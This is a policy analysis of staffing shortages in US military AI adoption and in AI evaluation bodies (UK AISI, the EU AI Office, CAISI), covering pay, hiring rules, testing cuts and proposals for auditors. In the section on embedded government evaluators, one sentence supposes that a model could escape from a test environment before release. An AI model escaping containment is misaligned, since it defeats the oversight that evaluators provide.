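Neither a reserve nor a contract would replace the permanent staff who do an informed buyer's everyday work. Few officials would call up reservists to read a routine contract or to ask why a supplier's test results look too good. A reserve also needs permanent staff at the agency to run its exercises, decide whom to call and understand the reservists' advice. Reservists could add to a small expert team in a crisis, but an agency with no such team might not recognize the crisis until its supplier reported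 it.

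## Whether staff shortages delay military AI

An armed force that is short of AI experts may depend heavily on its suppliers and still get its systems on time. The shortage delays a project only if it slows the tasks that the rest of the work has to wait for. Most projects have several tasks under way at once, and adding staff to the others would not bring the finish date forward.

### An invented example

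Suppose an army wants software that predicts when its trucks will break down. All the numbers here are invented. Three preparations start on the same day:

- hiring engineers takes 5 months
- getting access to the maintenance data takes 9 months
- purchasing the software takes 7 months

Once all three are finished, security approval takes 4 months and field testing takes 3. The army therefore waits 9 + 4 + 3 = 16 months.

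| Change to the plan | Preparation | Security approval | Field testing | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| Engineers start on day one | 9 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| Hiring takes 12 months | 12 | 4 | 3 | 19 |
| More data staff cut data access to 5 months | 7 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| More assessors cut security approval to 2 months | 9 | 2 | 3 | 14 |

The project would have to wait nine months for data, so hiring engineers faster than that, even instantly, would save no more time. Cutting hiring from 12 months to 5 would save only three months, because the engineers would then wait four months for the data.

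A staff shortage can also go unnoticed when it delays a step other than hiring engineers. Data access may take nine months because two overworked people handle every request, and security approval may take four because projects queue for one assessor. Fixing both shortages would bring the total down to 12 months. More staff would not help if the data's owner refused to release it, or if field testing had to wait for an annual exercise.

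A vacancy rate is therefore weak evidence of delay. A record of what each project waited for, and for how long, would be much better evidence.

### "AI-ready" by 2025

The National Security Commission on AI set 2025 as its target date for the country to be "AI-ready." DefenseScoop's *GAO urges Pentagon to better define and identify its AI workforce* explains that this means being organized and resourced to outcompete adversaries such as China and to defend against AI-enabled threats. That definition is too vague to determine whether the country met the target.

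One part of the goal, a workforce with deep AI expertise, is easier to check. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Pentagon had not identified its AI workforce by the end of 2025, and GAO's recommendations on the subject were still open in May 2026.

Yet AI had spread widely by then. CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, and GenAI.mil was open to staff across the department. The commissioners wrote before ChatGPT existed and could hardly have planned for a general-purpose tool that the Pentagon could license instead of building. The Pentagon spread AI without solving its staffing problem, although the count of uses doesn't show how well they work or how late they arrived.

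### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set more specific targets in the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a memo of January 9. It names seven lead projects:

| Project | Intended result |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | New ways of fighting with AI, tried out by elite units and technologists |
| Agent Network | AI agents that help to plan and run military operations |
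| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations, developed faster |
| Open Arsenal | Weapons based on technical intelligence "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Deterrence that relies less on fixed military postures |
| GenAI.mil | Leading AI models for all personnel, at every classification level |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work |

Each project has one leader, who reports progress monthly and had six months to give users a first demonstration. By May, the CDAO had rolled out one of the seven projects, GenAI.mil, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). GenAI.mil had launched a month before the strategy. The office had recently invited companies to submit proposals for Swarm Forge.

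Outsiders have trouble following what happened next. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reported in November that experts were urging the Pentagon to publish more about the CDAO, now called the SIO, as the office used to do.

GenAI.mil fell behind schedule. In January, Hegseth said that Grok would join the platform later that month, according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Grok was added on August 31, seven months late. Hegseth had also promised the world's leading models on every classified and unclassified network "very soon", but Vincent reports that the Pentagon had cleared Grok and ChatGPT only for sensitive unclassified data.

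The strategy's most demanding target is to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Before a model can run on a military network, officials must grant an "authority to operate", which certifies that the software is secure enough. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), by a Navy engineering officer writing in a personal capacity, found that approval routinely takes the Army, Navy and Air Force three to six months or longer. If this is right, the Pentagon could fill every engineering post and still miss the target by months. Extra staff would help only if they worked in the offices that grant approval.

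The services could also reduce the amount of work by accepting more of each other's evidence, so that the same testers could get through more systems. Courtney gives the example of maintenance software that the Air Force has certified for aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, Navy testers would start again and would not even have to read the Air Force's results. The Army needs separate approvals for its office network and for devices in the field. Congress has told the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to write common standards for assessing AI models.

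### What officials and auditors blame

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) provides the broadest official evidence on what makes AI hard to buy. GAO interviewed officials at five agencies, including the Pentagon, and examined 13 purchases, four of them military. Its sample was not representative, but all five agencies reported the same six kinds of difficulty, including access to experts.

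| Source | Obstacles listed | Staffing included? |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's memo | Data sharing, security approval, testing, contracting, hiring | Yes |
| Hegseth's January speech | Data sharing, security approval, testing, contracting | No |
| GAO on buying AI | Experts, data rights, slow purchasing, requirements, testing, price | Yes |
| Courtney | Security approval, data, testing standards, intellectual property, workforce, cybersecurity | Yes |

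Three of these four lists include staffing, always alongside several other obstacles. The lists can't be used to rank the causes because they don't show how many months of delay each one adds. The categories also overlap. An agency without experts will probably write poor requirements and test badly, so its staff shortage may account for three of GAO's six difficulties.

The clearest delay that GAO traces to missing experts occurred outside the Pentagon, at the cybersecurity agency CISA. Officials there fell behind on buying a system to detect unusual network activity because they had trouble getting data scientists and cybersecurity experts. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, officials lacked the expertise to set good criteria for choosing a supplier. But leaders there also said that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, including up to a year for approval. Data scientists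 play no part in the approval process, so hiring more of them would do little to shorten it.

To fix hiring, Hegseth's memo requires every part of the department to use special hiring and pay authorities and to submit an AI hiring plan within 60 days, although the civilian hiring freeze was still in force. The memo's rules on data are stricter, and anyone who refuses a CDAO request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting deputy, told Federal News Network that none of the AI the department is deploying will succeed unless the department gets its own data in order.

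Major weapons take more than 12 years on average, according to GAO's July 2026 assessment, far longer than AI software. The auditors blame overly optimistic schedules and technology that was not ready, and MeriTalk reports that they also found workforce problems. A month earlier, GAO had blamed incentives that make offices rush to award large contracts before they lose the money. Most of these programs are not AI programs, but their delays can hold up AI. Courtney notes that the Army usually manages a targeting aid for a ground vehicle as part of the vehicle program, so the software may be ready long before the vehicle is.

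A shortage of testers can even make weapons arrive sooner if they skip tests. In the truck example, skipping the field test would save three months but leave drivers to find the faults. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The number later rose to 45. The office's workload fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later, partly because some had finished testing or been canceled. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) still found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. GAO's main concern was that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, not that they would arrive late.

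### The CDAO's loss of standing

Until August 2025 the CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. A week after it moved under the research and engineering office, former Pentagon officials Plumb and Horowitz (2025) predicted in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* that the change would slow the Pentagon's adoption of AI. They argued that the CDAO's plans would now have to go through the normal, slow budget process, and that the armed forces would conclude AI was still a research project. They noted that under the old arrangement, a CDAO program to connect data and decisions across military headquarters had produced a basic working version in 18 months and spread worldwide six months later.

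Mapes said in May 2026 that the opposite had happened. He said the CDAO no longer had to maintain its own business office and could concentrate on delivering AI, and he thought AI had become more prominent in the department.

Radha Plumb used to run the CDAO and Mapes works for the official who took it over, so neither is neutral. The launch of GenAI.mil less than four months after the move supports Mapes's view. But GenAI.mil began by giving people a commercial chatbot, which is easier than changing how a headquarters makes decisions. The CDAO also lost many senior staff in 2025 and gained new powers over data in January 2026, so the effect of the move is hard to isolate.

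According to Bot Mutiny, GAO found that the CDAO was unlikely to fill vacancies in its Responsible AI team during the reorganization. If those vacancies cause delays, low pay won't be the main reason.

### One engineer with AI agents

AI may itself reduce the need for scarce engineers. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how one engineer, supervising Anthropic's Claude, moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code.

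If military software teams could work like this, the pay gap would matter less. An agency that needed five engineers instead of fifty could pay each far more from the same budget. However, the five would have to be good enough to supervise the agents and notice their mistakes, and companies probably pay such engineers a high premium.

Rewriting an existing program is also a favorable case, because engineers can check the new version against the old one. A new system for spotting enemy vehicles has no earlier version to check against, so somebody has to decide what counts as a correct answer, collect realistic test data and test how well the system works in fog.

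Some uses of AI in the Pentagon save ordinary staff time. Emil Michael said that AI can draft a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff work, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020. If every one took 200 hours, they would occupy about 135 people full time. The real saving is probably smaller, since many reports are presumably shorter and officials still have to check the drafts. Few of the people who write the reports could build AI systems, so saving their time would do little to ease a shortage of AI experts.

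An Army task force has "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team made up of AI agents, including network analysts, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The armed forces pay bonuses to keep cyber specialists, so such a team could ease a shortage. But the Army would first have to trust the agents to defend a network, which is a much bigger step than planning the team.

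### From writing code to checking it

Pentagon rules already require human checks on AI-written code. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since September, encourages AI-assisted programming but classes the resulting code as "unverified input". A person must approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety. All other AI-written code, including automated tests, needs about the same level of review and security testing as handwritten code.

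A rough calculation shows how this could move the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing it. If a careful reviewer read 1,000 lines a day (an invented rate), reading 535,000 lines would take 535 working days, or about two years. If only a tenth of the code affected security or safety, reading that part would still take more than ten weeks, compared with 11 days for the rewrite. Several reviewers could share the work, and automated tools could handle much of the rest. But an agency that bought better coding tools without adding reviewers would soon accumulate finished code that it couldn't use.

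AI can help with testing too, so this bottleneck may also ease. People would still have to choose the tests, decide how much risk to accept and connect the software to old equipment. These are jobs for evaluators and for engineers who know military systems, so AI agents seem more likely to change which experts the Pentagon lacks than to end the shortage.

Secrecy also limits the gain. Under the September instruction, engineers may put non-public code into a generative AI tool only if the tool is approved and runs on the department's own systems. An engineer at the Pentagon may have to wait months for permission to use a new model that an engineer at a start-up can try on the day of its release.

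Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a guide for Pentagon software teams, warns that code must meet the rules of the network where it will run, even if the team writes it on a less secure one. Checking tools may also be missing. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps told GAO it could not get Responsible AI tools in the classified environment.

One remedy is to build isolated computing areas inside ships and aircraft, where engineers can test AI-written software on live data without affecting the controls. An article in War on the Rocks argues that without these areas, crewed platforms will miss the benefits of faster coding while small uncrewed ones with lighter safety checks pull ahead. Building the areas takes money and engineers with security clearances, so a staff shortage could slow the spread of AI in this case.

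### Pace and order in the United States and China

Hegseth's memo describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and Plumb and Horowitz write that adoption will decide whether the United States or China wins it. Both texts argue for urgency, but neither includes a measure of how fast either country is adopting AI or a forecast that could be checked.

Predicting that the United States will lose its lead because of low public pay would require even more evidence. Low pay would have to cause the vacancies, the vacancies would have to lengthen the slowest steps, and China would have to avoid similar delays. Neither government publishes how many months vacancies add to its AI projects.

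Some shortages are still more likely to matter than others. In the United States, the people who approve software for military networks and test it there serve many projects, so one vacancy among them could delay a dozen systems, while an engineer missing from a single project delays only that project. In China, the weak testing and poorly prepared commanders that Chinese authors describe could leave the PLA with plenty of software that its units cannot use in combat.

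A shortage of testers could also affect which systems armed forces get first. A chatbot for travel forms needs much less testing than a targeting aid that has to work in the field without a network connection, so a force with few testers would tend to get the chatbot first. Both countries seem to be starting with office work, logistics and training, but they might choose that order out of caution even if they had enough testers. Hegseth is less cautious than most, and wrote in his memo that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". On that view, the Pentagon could field combat systems sooner without hiring more testers.

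## Staffing the bodies that test and oversee AI

Governments also need evaluators to test the most capable commercial models, whoever buys them. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and US CAISI recruit from much the same small group of people, but they offer different pay, hire under different rules and have different powers over the companies whose models they test.

| | UK AISI | EU AI Office | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
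| Staff | more than 100 technical staff | more than 140, over 40 of them on AI safety | just over 20 in late 2025 |
| Yearly funding | £66 million | not given | $10 million, plus a temporary loan |
| Access to models | companies agree to it | companies must give it if required | companies agree to it |
| Power to fine | no | yes | no |

The headcounts cover different jobs. The British figure, from the AI Security Institute, leaves out policy and operations staff, while the EU total includes staff working on any part of the AI Act.

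### How UK AISI hires

British civil service jobs normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition. In 2024 UK AISI told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates this hiring, that the people it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. That is probably fast even for a company, but ordinary civil service competitions take far longer.

The law lets the Civil Service Commission exempt a job from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. UK AISI's parent department argued that the team had to start work quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the necessary skills. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the resulting "Class Approval". The Commission approves a type of role and a way of assessing candidates, and UK AISI can then hire a small number of people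 within those limits. Candidates still go through several technical and behavioral interviews. UK AISI reports on whom it hires, and the Commission publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts. After a successful trial, the Commission raised the number of exceptions the department could use.

UK AISI also interviews and chooses its own recruits, so they don't have to wait on a shared list for an agency to notice them, as US Tech Force candidates did. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, said the new process let it compete for people whom employers worldwide want. She was speaking for the Commission's own website, and the Commission gives no figures for how many people UK AISI hired this way or how long it took. The exceptions give departments specialist skills only for a fixed period, so some of UK AISI's experts may later have to compete for their own jobs or leave.

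### Powers before people in Brussels

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers and, where necessary, access to their models. It can also order corrective action and impose fines.

After news of Mythos, an Anthropic model, a Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the European Commission had the technical capacity to enforce its AI rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied with the AI Office's 2026 headcount. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that she also said most of the roughly 40 safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That is a respectable team, about twice the size of CAISSI in late 2025, but the headcount doesn't show how many of the 40 can test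 a frontier model themselves or how many posts were empty.

The European Commission later invited applications for about 40 more enforcement jobs, which would enlarge the office by more than a quarter. The call covers lawyers, operations staff and paralegals as well as evaluators. Applicants had until September 8, 2026 to express interest. The office expects to hire during 2027, so the first of these recruits would start at least five months after it gained its full powers.

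The hiring rules are also much stricter than UK AISI's. Candidates must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a general computer-based test. The office keeps a database of people who have expressed interest and consults it whenever a post becomes vacant. It may invite candidates to take the test or attend an interview even when there is no job to fill. A researcher with an offer from a company is unlikely to wait for a vacancy.

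The office pays evaluators far less before tax than UK AISI does, and it had trouble hiring in 2025, so low pay may well keep some of the 40 posts empty. But higher pay would not help if the posts were not funded. Their number depends on the EU's budget, and the Commission has reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment.

### The price of CAISSI's tasks

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated what it would cost CAISI to carry out every task the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it. IFP researchers talked to people at leading evaluation organizations, estimated the staff needed for each task, and compared the results with similar bodies such as UK AISI.

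| Task | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Develop tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitor AI progress and run tests | $13.7 million |
| Share findings and work with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Support staff, overhead, outside contracts and computing | about $32 million |
| Total | up to $84 million |

A minimal version of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would run basic tests and skip many secondary tasks, would cost $26 million. In fiscal 2026 the actual center had about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

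IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the General Schedule in Washington in 2025, and an all-in cost of about $350,000 per employee. At that rate:

- $10 million ÷ $350,000 = about 28 people, with nothing left for computers
- $52 million, the cost of the first four tasks ÷ $350,000 = about 149 people

IFP wants a bigger CAISI, and the specialists it consulted probably do too. IFP admits that using one salary for everyone overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. Its total is still believable given UK AISI's £66 million, or about $89 million at $1.35 to the pound.

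Staff and overhead account for roughly $71 million of the $84 million. If CAISSI doubled its spending on each employee to offer better pay, the total would rise to about $155 million. That is far more than the $10 million the unit gets from Congress, but less than the price of two F-35 fighter jets, which IFP estimates at about $84 million each. The federal government could afford it, so Congress and the administration are choosing how many evaluators to employ and how well to pay them.

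The administration and members of Congress have so far proposed much less. The administration asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027, roughly enough to pay for IFP's minimal version. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would provide $20 million, which is too little for that version. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that some lawmakers wanted more, but a House rule kept them from exceeding the appropriations committee's limit. Another draft bill would authorize $100 million.

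CAISSI has also stopped recruiting. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on September 30, 2026, listed six teams, including those that test models for cyber and biological risks. None was hiring, so even evaluators willing to accept the salary had no openings to apply for.

### Does pay explain the British record?

The documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISSI found, according to Transformer. This is a rough measure of their work, because CAISSI may have reported faults privately or to officials with security clearances, but it suggests that UK AISI's larger team was more useful to the companies, or at least more visible.

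Pay is probably part of the explanation. Without their allowance, UK AISI's best-paid evaluators would earn about half as much, and many would surely leave.

UK AISI's pay is not especially high compared with CAISSI's, though. Its top advertised salary, about $196,000 at the same exchange rate, is almost exactly the salary IFP assumes for CAISSI, and CAISSI can pay its most senior scientists more through a special pay authority. American evaluators can earn more at companies than British ones can, so the same salary is less attractive in San Francisco than in London. But the gap between public and company pay is wide in both cities, so pay seems unlikely to explain most of the threefold difference in staff.

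The difference in funding is a better explanation. According to Transformer, UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press puts the funding ratio at about eight to one because it counts only CAISI's $10 million from Congress, not the loan. By either estimate, CAISI could not have paid for a team of UK AISI's size, whatever salary it offered.

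Several other differences make it hard to isolate the effect of pay:

- **Location:** UK AISI is in London, where several AI companies have offices. CAISSI has offices in Washington and San Francisco, so its staff can work near the developers, but those developers can also easily hire them away. Brussels has much less of an AI industry to recruit from.
- **Hiring freedom:** UK AISI has its exceptions from open competition. CAISSI can employ only US citizens, and its staff must work in person.
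- **Mandate:** UK AISI does research on how to make AI safer as well as testing models, and it can distribute more than £15 million in grants. CAISSI concentrates more on national security, standards and foreign models. A researcher might prefer the British job at the same salary.
- **Computing:** UK AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. IFP's full budget for CAISSI would include about $6 million a year for computing. One figure is the value of machines that many people share and the other is annual spending, but UK AISI's researchers can probably run much larger experiments.

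UK AISI also had the backing of the prime minister's office. Leung advises the prime minister on AI in addition to her job at UK AISI, so the institute's findings can reach the top of government directly. People who could earn more elsewhere may care a great deal about whether anyone will act on their results.

Recruitment at the EU AI Office will help show whether enforcement powers can make up for low pay. Its evaluators, unlike those at UK AISI or CAISI, can take part in investigations that end in fines. If the office fills its 40 posts in 2027 with good people, that would suggest that a strong mandate attracts them despite low pay. If it can't fill them, pay, the language rules and the slow hiring process would all be possible causes.

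### A testing unit without a permanent head

CAISSI's small team is widely thought to include some of the best technical people in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. So CAISSI has attracted a few excellent people on government pay, and its recent troubles have mostly come from higher up in government.

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of CAISI's parent institute has since been its acting director. UK AISI also has an interim director, so a testing body can still function under a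 temporary head, but UK AISI's previous director was not dismissed over a past employer.

In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Earlier that month, President Trump had ordered the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and CISA, the cybersecurity agency, to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepted that some of this work had to be secret, but in a letter published by his office (2026) he asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, because outside researchers and companies use its findings. He cited its work on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

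The National Security Agency (NSA) has far more cybersecurity experts than CAISI, so moving tests there may not make them worse. But the NSA's director decides when developers and researchers may see the results, so the public might end up knowing less about dangerous models while the government knows more.

Reports in the autumn cast doubt on CAISSI's independence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story on ABC News, reported that CAISSI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting informally to the White House. Its account of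 the reporting arrangement relies on two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the arrangement.

Critics of the arrangement told the Associated Press that officials could alter or suppress CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring CAISSI more attention and money. Both could happen. UK AISI's links to the prime minister's office seem to have helped it, but it has also kept publishing, so outsiders can check at least some of its work.

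Earlier in the year, CAISSI's bigger problem was being ignored. Its staff appear to have tested Mythos and Fable days before the Commerce Department restricted their export. Transformer's account of the decision concludes that CAISSI's evaluations had little influence, and is mostly about White House staff, the Treasury secretary and business leaders whom the president listened to. Higher salaries might have produced better tests, but the results would have gone to the same officials, and nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISSI.

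Good staff would matter more under a proposal to bar companies from releasing a frontier model until CAISI had assessed it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a rule would bind only "in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". A team of 20 could hardly keep up with every release. It would have to delay models for months or approve them after a superficial check, and companies would press for the superficial check.

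### The Pentagon's independent testers

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in combat or in trials. The office oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and its director reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. In December 2024 it issued the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which sets out procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

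Less than six months later, Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilian posts. Its troubles since then raise the same question as CAISSI's, which is whether low pay or a political decision left it short of staff. The numbers make this one fairly easy to answer. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that people were working in 106 of the office's 126 civilian posts at the time:

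- posts vacant before the cut: 126 − 106 = 20
- posts abolished: 126 − 30 = 96

Low pay could explain at most 20 vacancies, while Hegseth's cut abolished almost five times as many posts. Counts of the staff before the cut vary. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had only 82 civilians, which would mean 44 vacancies, still fewer than half the number of posts abolished.

Hegseth (2025), in *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. None of his stated reasons concerned recruitment. He expected to save $300 million a year. Abolishing 96 posts would save only about $34 million, even at the $350,000 per person that IFP assumes for AI evaluators, so most of the expected savings must have come from elsewhere. Much of the rest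 was probably spending on outside experts, because the same order ended the office's contractor support.

Those contractors will be hard to replace. William LaPlante, formerly the Pentagon's top acquisition official, described those who can test a complex weapon as "people you can’t just grab off the street". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* quotes him in a discussion of how new technologies, including AI, are making weapons more complex. For about two months after losing the contractors, the remaining staff had trouble accessing the Pentagon's raw test data, because one of those contractors, the Institute for Defense Analyses, manages it.

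The office had regained some posts by January 2026, but unevenly. GAO found that the cyber assessment team was back to nine of its 10 posts, the space team had nine of 14, and the land warfare team had five of its former 19. None of the teams specializes in AI, so an officer overseeing an autonomous ground vehicle would need to know about both vehicles and machine learning, or find a colleague who does.

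Testers' rank matters as well as their number. Hegseth's order abolished the senior executive posts held by the office's deputy directors. In an August letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of Congress argued that these officials had put the office on a more equal footing with the military leaders who run weapons programs. The letter quotes GAO's finding that this standing affected how seriously the armed forces took the testers. Without that standing, testers may find a serious fault and still fail to get it fixed.

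The testers can also check only the programs on their list. In February 2026 the office oversaw about 15 of the roughly 110 efforts under the middle tier of acquisition, a fast Pentagon purchasing route for prototypes and systems that it wants within a few years. The office's staff told GAO that the armed forces could use this route to avoid some realistic tests. AI systems that commanders want quickly are obvious candidates for it.

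Higher pay could help the Pentagon rebuild its testing staff, even though low pay did not cause the losses. In a report on testing resources, the office, known as DOT&E, wrote that the department must recruit, train and retain talented people in fields including AI. Some former testers have presumably found other jobs, and people who lost a government post in 2025 may want more money, or more security, before they take another.

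AI could take over some of the missing testers' work. The members of Congress asked Hegseth how automation and AI might supplement the office's staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Agriculture Department, who said in October that staff and resource cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a person involved in every AI task. He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and constant network monitoring. That may be sensible for routine IT, but for weapons, someone still has to judge whether the agent's report is right, which is hard if the people with the expertise to do so were dismissed.

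### What lawmakers can find out

Congress learned most of this from GAO, which audited the test office over about six months. The audit report lists six staff and a director, who compared staffing records, read documents and interviewed officials. They didn't need to build or test an AI model, so an auditor can expose a shortage of experts without employing many itself.

Auditors would need deeper technical knowledge to judge whether a targeting system had passed a fair test. GAO could borrow or hire a few specialists to make that judgment, but it would also depend on the Pentagon for test data. GAO suggested that the Pentagon might need its own digital store for such data, because it relies on a contractor's.

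GAO can recommend changes but cannot order them. In December 2025 it made 13 recommendations on how the Pentagon tests weapons. According to the lawmakers' letter, the department had addressed none of them by August. The Pentagon had also not given Congress a required analysis of the cuts as of May 2026. The lawmakers asked 26 detailed questions, many taken from GAO's findings. A committee with more technical staff might have written better questions, but the Pentagon could still have left them unanswered.

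German and British lawmakers have had similar trouble with their defense ministries. Technical advisers would help the lawmakers spot evasive answers, but couldn't supply figures that a ministry keeps secret or has never collected.

Public reports, which reach more people than letters do, have also become scarcer. By July 31, 2026, the Pentagon had removed all of the test office's unclassified annual reports from its website. LaPlante said the annual report makes everyone more accountable because journalists cover it and Congress takes notice. The Pentagon had already paid for the reports, and keeping them online would have taken hardly any staff.

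### Outside auditors by the end of December

Private auditors could do some of the work that public bodies lack the staff for. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House that by December 31 each would hire outside auditors and form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models. By January 31, the companies must have minimum standards for their internal controls in place, and each aims to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

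The promises are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31, before anyone has tested a model. The companies also made the agreement with a task force whose vice chairs include Emil Michael, who buys AI for the Pentagon from some of them and wants their models soon, though he may also want them to be safe.

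Private auditors have advantages over a government unit. They can hire foreigners, start without waiting for Congress and pay higher salaries, as METR does. The White House can't dismiss a private auditor's director after four days, although it could presumably pressure the companies that hire the auditor.

The biggest weakness is that the company chooses and pays its auditor. Suppose an auditor finds a fault that would delay a new model by two months. If it insists on the delay, the company may hire a more accommodating auditor next year. Auditors of company accounts face the same temptation, but the law requires the audit and regulators can punish auditors who do it badly. A coalition of advocacy groups including ARI (2026) told Senate leaders in September, before Trump's accord, that audits must be mandatory and independent, because voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies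 will allow them to".

Auditing could also worsen the shortage of public evaluators. Suppose each of the six companies needed 10 more evaluators for its internal team, and its auditor needed another 10. Together they would need 120, while UK AISI reports having at least 100 technical staff. The hiring numbers are invented, and real demand may be smaller because some of the companies already have large safety teams. If the companies and auditors had only a few weeks to find experienced evaluators, the obvious places to recruit them would be other auditors, universities, UK AISI and CAISSI.

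Public testing may even be simpler when there are few developers to test. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier developers and says a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than creating a new auditing industry. CAISI's recent history weakens the argument about independence. Although an official tester doesn't rely on the companies for income, it does depend on politicians who may want a particular answer.

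A mixed system could reduce both dangers. Under one draft House bill, CAISSI would license auditors, and every frontier developer would have to use a licensed one, though it would not have to follow the auditor's advice. CAISSI would need enough evaluators to recognize bad audits. It might need far fewer people for this than for testing every model itself, but probably more than it had in late 2025.

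### Government evaluators inside the companies

Lawmakers disagree about who should do the testing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals that would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organizations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before staff or customers used them.

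An evaluator inside the company could see a model much earlier than an outside evaluator who gets access shortly before release. Early access matters because a model can cause harm before release, for example by escaping from a test environment. The inside evaluator could also talk to the engineers who trained the model and notice when a problem was missing from the official account.

CAISI does not have enough staff for this. Placing 10 evaluators at each of five developers would take 50 people and cost about $17.5 million a year on IFP's figures. That is more than CAISI's entire budget for fiscal 2026, and it does not include staff in Washington to compare the results. But the cost is small by federal standards, and a Congress willing to pass such a strict law would probably pay for the evaluators too.

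Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Hashim and colleagues call that a very long wait, given how fast AI is advancing. CAISSI might need most of that time to hire staff, because federal hiring and security clearances are slow. UK AISI's exceptions suggest that a government can speed up hiring if it wants to.

Pay could matter more in these jobs than almost anywhere else in government. An evaluator earning less than $200,000 would work every day beside engineers earning $500,000 or more, who would see firsthand whether the evaluator was worth hiring. The government could require a waiting period of, for example, two years before former evaluators could work for a company they had tested. This would protect their independence but make the job less attractive, so CAISSI would probably have to pay more to fill it.
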